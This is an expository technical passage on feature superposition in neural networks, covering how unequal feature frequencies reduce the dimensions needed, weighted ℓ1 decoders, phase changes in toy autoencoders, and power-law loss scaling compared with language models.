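If the features are independent, identifying the active ones takes H(p_i) bits for feature i, or Σ H(p_i) bits in total. Because H is concave, unequal probabilities always require fewer bits than equal ones with the same average. For example, 400 on/off features with p = 0.01 require 32.3 bits. If half have p = 0.019 and half have p = 0.001, four are still active on average, but the total falls to 29.4 bits, of which the frequent half accounts for 27.2.

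When all probabilities are small, Σ p_i ln(1/p_i) is the natural replacement for k ln(m/k), and the two are equal if every p_i is k/m. With q_i = p_i/k for feature i's share of all activations, the new sum becomes

Σ p_i ln(1/p_i) = k ln(M/k), where M = e^(−Σ q_i ln q_i).

An effective number of features M replaces the actual number m. Bereska and colleagues apply the same formula to the activity of a sparse autoencoder's candidate features. In the example, M is 244 for the 400 features, so the C = 1 formula gives 16.4 dimensions instead of 18.4.

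The more unequal the frequencies, the fewer bits it takes to identify the active features. Suppose that 10,240 features have probabilities proportional to 1/i^1.2, where i is the feature's rank by frequency, and that one feature is active on average. Identifying the active ones takes 8.6 bits, about as many as for 147 equally frequent features. If all 10,240 were equally frequent, it would take 14.8 bits.

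These savings apply to typical inputs. A uniform guarantee must cover inputs whose active features are all rare, so it still requires about k log(m/k) dimensions. Adding up the entropies also assumes that features activate independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, interference can even help reconstruction.

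### Decoders that use the frequencies

Ordinary ℓ1 minimisation can't benefit from unequal frequencies because it treats all features alike. With a random matrix and typical inputs, the number of dimensions it needs depends only on the total share of active features. For 400 non-negative features with 4 active on average, it needs about 21 dimensions in both versions of the example.

*Weighted ℓ1 Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Prior Information* (Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues, 2009) minimises Σ w_i|x_i| instead of Σ|x_i|. Features that are less likely to be active get a larger weight w_i, so the decoder uses them only when the hidden vector gives strong evidence for them. The analysis covers a random normal matrix and two classes of features with different activation probabilities. In simulations with 200 features and 100 measurements, well-chosen weights recovered more inputs than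 ordinary ℓ1 minimisation, and the best weights depended on the activation probabilities.

The longer paper by Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues (2010), *Analyzing Weighted ℓ1 Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Nonuniform Sparse Models*, extends the method to any number of classes. In its main example, 30 percent of the features are active in one half and 5 percent in the other, and the best weight for the sparser half is about 2.5 times the weight for the denser half.

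With weights, the parameter α in the earlier threshold formula for ℓ1 minimisation can take a different value for each class. At the best weights, the number of dimensions required is the sum of what each class would need if the layer measured it separately. Khajehnejad and colleagues prove this for the special case where every feature in one class is active. In their main example, the formula gives d = 0.425m with the best weights and d = 0.471m without weights, a reduction of about 10 percent. The best weight ratio under the formula is nearer 2 than 2.5, but the dimensions required at the two ratios differ by less than 1 percent. For the 400 features with p = 0.019 and p = 0.001, the best weights reduce the requirement from 20.9 to 18.5 dimensions, or 11 percent, while the entropy falls by 9 percent.

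The decoder needs at least approximate frequencies. In the 2010 paper, Khajehnejad and colleagues prove that slightly wrong classes cause only small recovery errors if there are enough measurements. *Weighted ℓ1-Minimization for Sparse Recovery under Arbitrary Prior Information* (2016) gives every entry its own weight and warns that overly aggressive weights can make the reconstruction worse.

A toy autoencoder can learn the frequencies during training and adjust each feature's bias to them, so that rarer features get a higher threshold.

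### A rare feature can share a dimension at almost no cost

The two-feature network shows how rarity differs from low importance. Suppose that two equally important features have activation probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₂ the smaller. An antipodal pair makes errors only when both are active, so its expected loss is p₁p₂/3. Dropping the rarer feature and always outputting its average costs p₂/3 − p₂²/4. Sharing is better when

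p₁ < 1 − ¾p₂.

For equal probabilities, this is the familiar limit of 4/7. If the second feature is very rare, sharing is better unless the first is active on almost every input. A low-importance feature is worth storing this way only if its importance is above a minimum, about 0.5 percent of its partner's at p = 0.01. There is no minimum activation probability, because making a feature rarer reduces both the benefit of storing it and the interference it causes.

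Frequency also determines which features should be paired. With two dimensions and four features at p = 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, pairing the two frequent features gives a loss of 0.0034. Pairing each frequent feature with a rare one gives 0.0007, about a fifth as much. With equal frequencies and unequal importance, the choice of partners made no difference.

### The pentagon that loses a corner

Rare features can still drop out when storing them forces the others into a worse arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five identical features, which form a regular pentagon in two dimensions at p = 0.05. They changed the frequency of one feature and retrained the network.

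The other four features moved away from that feature when it became more frequent and towards it when it became rarer. The pentagon stretched smoothly until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Below that frequency, the best solution jumped to two antipodal pairs at right angles, and the network dropped the fifth feature.

Comparing the losses of the two arrangements shows why. With two pairs, the four remaining features have a total loss of 0.0017, and the dropped feature adds a loss equal to nearly a third of its activation probability. The table uses a regular pentagon with the length and bias that work best for very rare features.

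| Activation probability of the fifth feature | Loss of the regular pentagon | Loss of two pairs, fifth feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (same as the others) | 0.0091 | 0.0177 |
| 0.02 (2.5 times rarer) | 0.0074 | 0.0082 |
| 0.0167 (3 times rarer) | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 0.01 (5 times rarer) | 0.0068 | 0.0050 |

As the fifth feature becomes rarer, the loss of the two pairs falls quickly because nearly all of it comes from that feature. The pentagon's loss falls slowly because most of it comes from interference among the other four features. Even if the fifth feature never occurred, a regular pentagon would have a loss of 0.0063. In this estimate, the two losses are equal when the fifth feature is 3 times rarer, which is somewhat rarer than at the crossing in the experiment.

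Training often gets stuck in the worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues could plot the losses of both. The points fell on two curves, one for each arrangement, and the curves crossed where the best solution jumped. This confirmed that the jump is a first-order phase change.

### Frequencies that follow a power law

In large networks, many features may differ in frequency at once. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore trained toy autoencoders on data where a feature's probability falls with its rank i. The largest had 10,240 features, between 8 and 1,024 hidden dimensions, and an average of one active feature per input. They compared a power law proportional to 1/i^1.2, an exponential decline and a linear decline. In smaller networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, they varied α in the power law 1/i^α from 0 to 2.

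Liu, Liu and Gore also controlled how many features the network stored. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. With enough of it, the network stored only about one feature per dimension, mostly the most frequent ones, and the directions of the others shrank to nearly zero length. Replacing weight decay with a term that pulls each direction towards length 1 made the network store every feature. They call these two regimes weak and strong superposition.

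If a feature counts as stored when its direction is longer than 1/2, the large networks in strong superposition stored all 10,240 features, so they stored 1,280 per dimension with 8 dimensions and 10 per dimension with 1,024. With the same data and width, the count depended on a training setting.

#### How the loss falls with width

In weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from the dropped features, so it is proportional to the sum of their probabilities. If the network stores the d most frequent features and the frequencies follow a power law with α above 1, that sum is roughly proportional to d^(1−α) as long as m is much larger than d. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent. The measured exponents agreed with this prediction in the networks that came closest to storing d features perfectly. With exponential or linear frequencies, the loss in this regime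 did not follow a power law.

In strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for all three distributions. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for the exponential decline, 1.0 ± 0.1 for the power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for the linear decline. Liu, Liu and Gore attribute this scaling to interference, since typical squared overlaps are about 1/d. Raising the average number of active features increased the loss roughly in proportion but left the exponent unchanged.

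However, only a limited number of features can have small overlaps. At most d(d + 1)/2 directions can all have the same absolute overlap, the arrangement that minimizes the largest overlap. In the trained networks, about d²/2 features, or all of them if there were fewer, had vectors longer than 1. These were mostly the frequent features, and their overlaps were close to the theoretical minimum. The other features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps.

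If the frequencies fall steeply enough, these poorly stored features dominate the loss. The total probability of features beyond rank d²/2 scales roughly as d^(−2(α−1)). The measured loss exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it began to increase with α around α = 1.5. Liu, Liu and Gore call this rule an observation because they did not solve the model and can't predict where the regime changes. They also consider the division into well and poorly stored features too simple, and suggest that the room for a feature may shrink continuously as its frequency falls.

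The 1/d law doesn't determine how many features are stored, because in strong superposition that number was fixed at m and extra dimensions only reduced the interference. The approximation by Guo and colleagues also gives a loss proportional to m/d when every feature is stored. For a fixed tolerated error, the number of features can then grow in proportion to d, as in the compressed-sensing bound for fixed activation probabilities.

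### Comparison with language models

Liu, Liu and Gore tested the 1/d law on four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into scores for the next token. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, and the mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/d. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^β, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. The fit gave β = 0.91 ± 0.04, and a similar estimate from published results on the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

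The match is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of how many features a layer stores. The evidence for strong superposition is that no token's direction has a length near zero. By that measure, any model with more than fifty thousand tokens and a few thousand dimensions has more than ten tokens per dimension. This count doesn't test the k log(m/k) bound, because predicting the next token requires picking out only one token at a time, and even a few dimensions can hold any number of features when only one is active. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from additional layers that process the text better. They also leave open why language models would be in strong superposition without a training term that pushes them there.

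*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) combines the 1/d law with a loss term proportional to 1/depth and another inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, and fits the formula to the Pythia models. The formula agrees well with the data, but the fit fixes the exponents in advance, so it shows that 1/d is compatible with these models without testing it against other exponents.

A follow-up by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, looks at training time instead of width. They trained a network to reproduce 1,024 features whose probabilities follow a power law with exponent a. Without superposition, the network learns the features in order of frequency, and the number learned after t steps is proportional to t^(1/a). If all features are equally important, the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/a), which is only t^(−0.09) for a = 1.1. When the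 features shared 128 to 512 dimensions, the network learned them all in parallel, and the loss fell roughly as 1/t for every exponent they tried. The encoder was a fixed random matrix, so the network could not drop a feature by shrinking its direction. The result therefore shows how quickly a network learns features that already share dimensions, but not which features it would store.

The different exponents for training time, 1 and 1/3, may result from different loss functions. Chen and colleagues use squared error, while *Neural Scaling Universality* attributes the 1/3 to the softmax function, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities.

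### What a single count hides

When frequencies are unequal, the number of features per dimension depends heavily on rare features that take up little capacity. In the example with 400 features, the C = 1 version of the entropy formula gives 16.4 dimensions, or 24 features per dimension. Without the 200 rare features, it gives 15.1 dimensions, or 13 features per dimension. The ratio nearly halves, although the layer needs only 8 percent fewer dimensions and the remaining features account for 95 percent of all activations.

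Conversely, two layers can both store one feature per dimension but cover very different shares of all activations. With 10,240 features and probabilities proportional to 1/i^1.2, a layer that stores the 8 most frequent features covers 49 percent of activations, and one that stores the top 1,024 covers 90 percent.

The same count can also include features of very different quality. Suppose every feature has normally distributed interference with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a threshold that makes false readings rarer than true activations. By the earlier estimate for strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the network then loses about 4 percent of a feature's mean square if the feature is active on one input in 10, 8 percent for one in 100, 12 percent for one in 1,000 and 16 percent for one in 10,000. At a tolerance of 10 percent, only the first two features would count as stored, although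 all four have the same interference.

Trained networks can widen these differences by giving frequent features more room. In the strong-superposition networks of Liu, Liu and Gore, less frequent features overlapped more with each other, with mean squared overlaps close to 1 in some cases. Directions that overlap this much are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, and a decoder can hardly tell the nearly parallel ones apart. The rule that counts directions longer than 1/2 still includes all of them.

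*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a similar picture to explain why, as language and vision models grow, the number of neurons with close counterparts in other models increases more slowly than the total number of neurons. The paper assumes that the importance of features, which partly reflects their frequency, follows a power law, and that making a feature cleaner helps less the cleaner it already is. Under these assumptions, networks represent the important features cleanly and leave the rest mixed.

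A more informative report would divide the features into bands by frequency, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 and from 0.01 to 0.001, and give the number stored and the R² for each band. This takes no extra training in a toy network, where the frequencies are known. In a language model, both the features and their frequencies have to be estimated, and the rarest features are the hardest to find.
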